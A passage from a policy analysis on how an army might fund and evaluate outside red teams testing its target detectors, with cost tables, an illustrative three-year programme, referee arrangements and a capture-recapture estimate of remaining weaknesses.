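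The problem extends beyond red teams. In June 2026 DoW OIG summarised 12 of its reports on how the department finds and repairs software flaws. In one case, a defence agency had offered staff mobile apps with known weaknesses, including one the government had published in August 2020.

AI may widen the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

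An example shows how this affects the number of teams worth hiring. Suppose the army has $10 million and a detector with 100 flaws. Each independent team costs $1 million and finds 30 percent of the flaws, and each repair costs $100,000.

| Teams | Flaws found | Repairs the remaining money can buy | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 80 | 51 |
| 3 | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| 4 | 76 | 60 | 60 |
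| 5 | 83 | 50 | 50 |

Three teams give the best result here. With five, the army knows about 83 flaws but repairs fewer than it would with two. The example understates the value of the larger programme because it treats all flaws as equally serious, whereas an army that knows of 83 flaws can choose the worst 50 to repair. Some detector flaws also have no lasting repair, but knowing about them is still useful if troops can rely on another sensor.

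DoW OIG's 12 reports made 41 recommendations about finding and repairing flaws. The department had completed 35 of them, and inspectors checked that it had. The high completion rate may be partly because some recommendations were seven years old, but it also suggests that units will act on a finding if somebody keeps asking about it. Such follow-up would cost much less than another red team.

Red-teaming competes with ordinary field tests for money. An army that has never measured how often its detector misses uncamouflaged trucks in rain should do that before paying anyone to design camouflage. After that, the two compete less, because they can share the drone, the road and the crew, which make up much of the cost of either. A red team that joins a trial the army has already planned may need only a few extra days.

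### An illustration of a modest programme

The programme below is an illustration with invented sums. It would test two detectors a year and cost $6 million a year for three years. The total, $18 million, is a little more than four times the size of Kitware's contract.

| Yearly spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three outside teams with different methods, at $800,000 each | $2.4 million |
| Repairs and retests | $1.8 million |
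| Extra days at field trials the army has already planned | $1.0 million |
| A public contest on a surrogate detector | $0.4 million |
| A referee and staff to sort findings and follow up repairs | $0.4 million |

One team might specialise in camera images, another in radar and jamming, and the third in networks and training data. Each would have to train two beginners. The money for repairs would cover retraining the detector and small software changes, while the office that bought the detector would pay for anything larger, such as new cameras.

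A detector would enter the programme only if its owner had measured its ordinary performance, agreed on what the teams could attack, and promised to answer every serious finding in writing within 90 days. The fund would belong to an office that neither buys nor builds detectors. If an owner refused access after the programme started, the teams would move to another detector and the referee would record the reason.

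The army's internal team would first test the same version of each detector as the outside teams, for the same number of days, and give the referee a sealed list of its findings, which the outside teams would not see. The referee would then measure success by counting the serious weaknesses that only the outside teams found, that field trials confirmed, and that led within a year to a lasting repair or a change in how troops used the detector. If there were 12 of these after three years, each would have cost $1.5 million. A defence ministry could compare that figure with the cost of adding people to the internal team.

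The lists would also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remained. Suppose one team found 12 in a detector, another found 10, and 6 appeared on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the second team's list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses. The first team found 6 of those 10, so its 12 findings would be about 60 percent of the total, which makes the total about 20. The two teams together found 16, so about 4 would remain. If they used similar methods, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

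The government should set the minimum result before it makes the first payment. It might decide to end the programme if the outside teams find fewer than six serious weaknesses in three years, and to spend the money on the internal team and ordinary field tests instead. The outside teams would know this from the start and might be tempted to exaggerate their findings, so the referee would decide which weaknesses count as serious.
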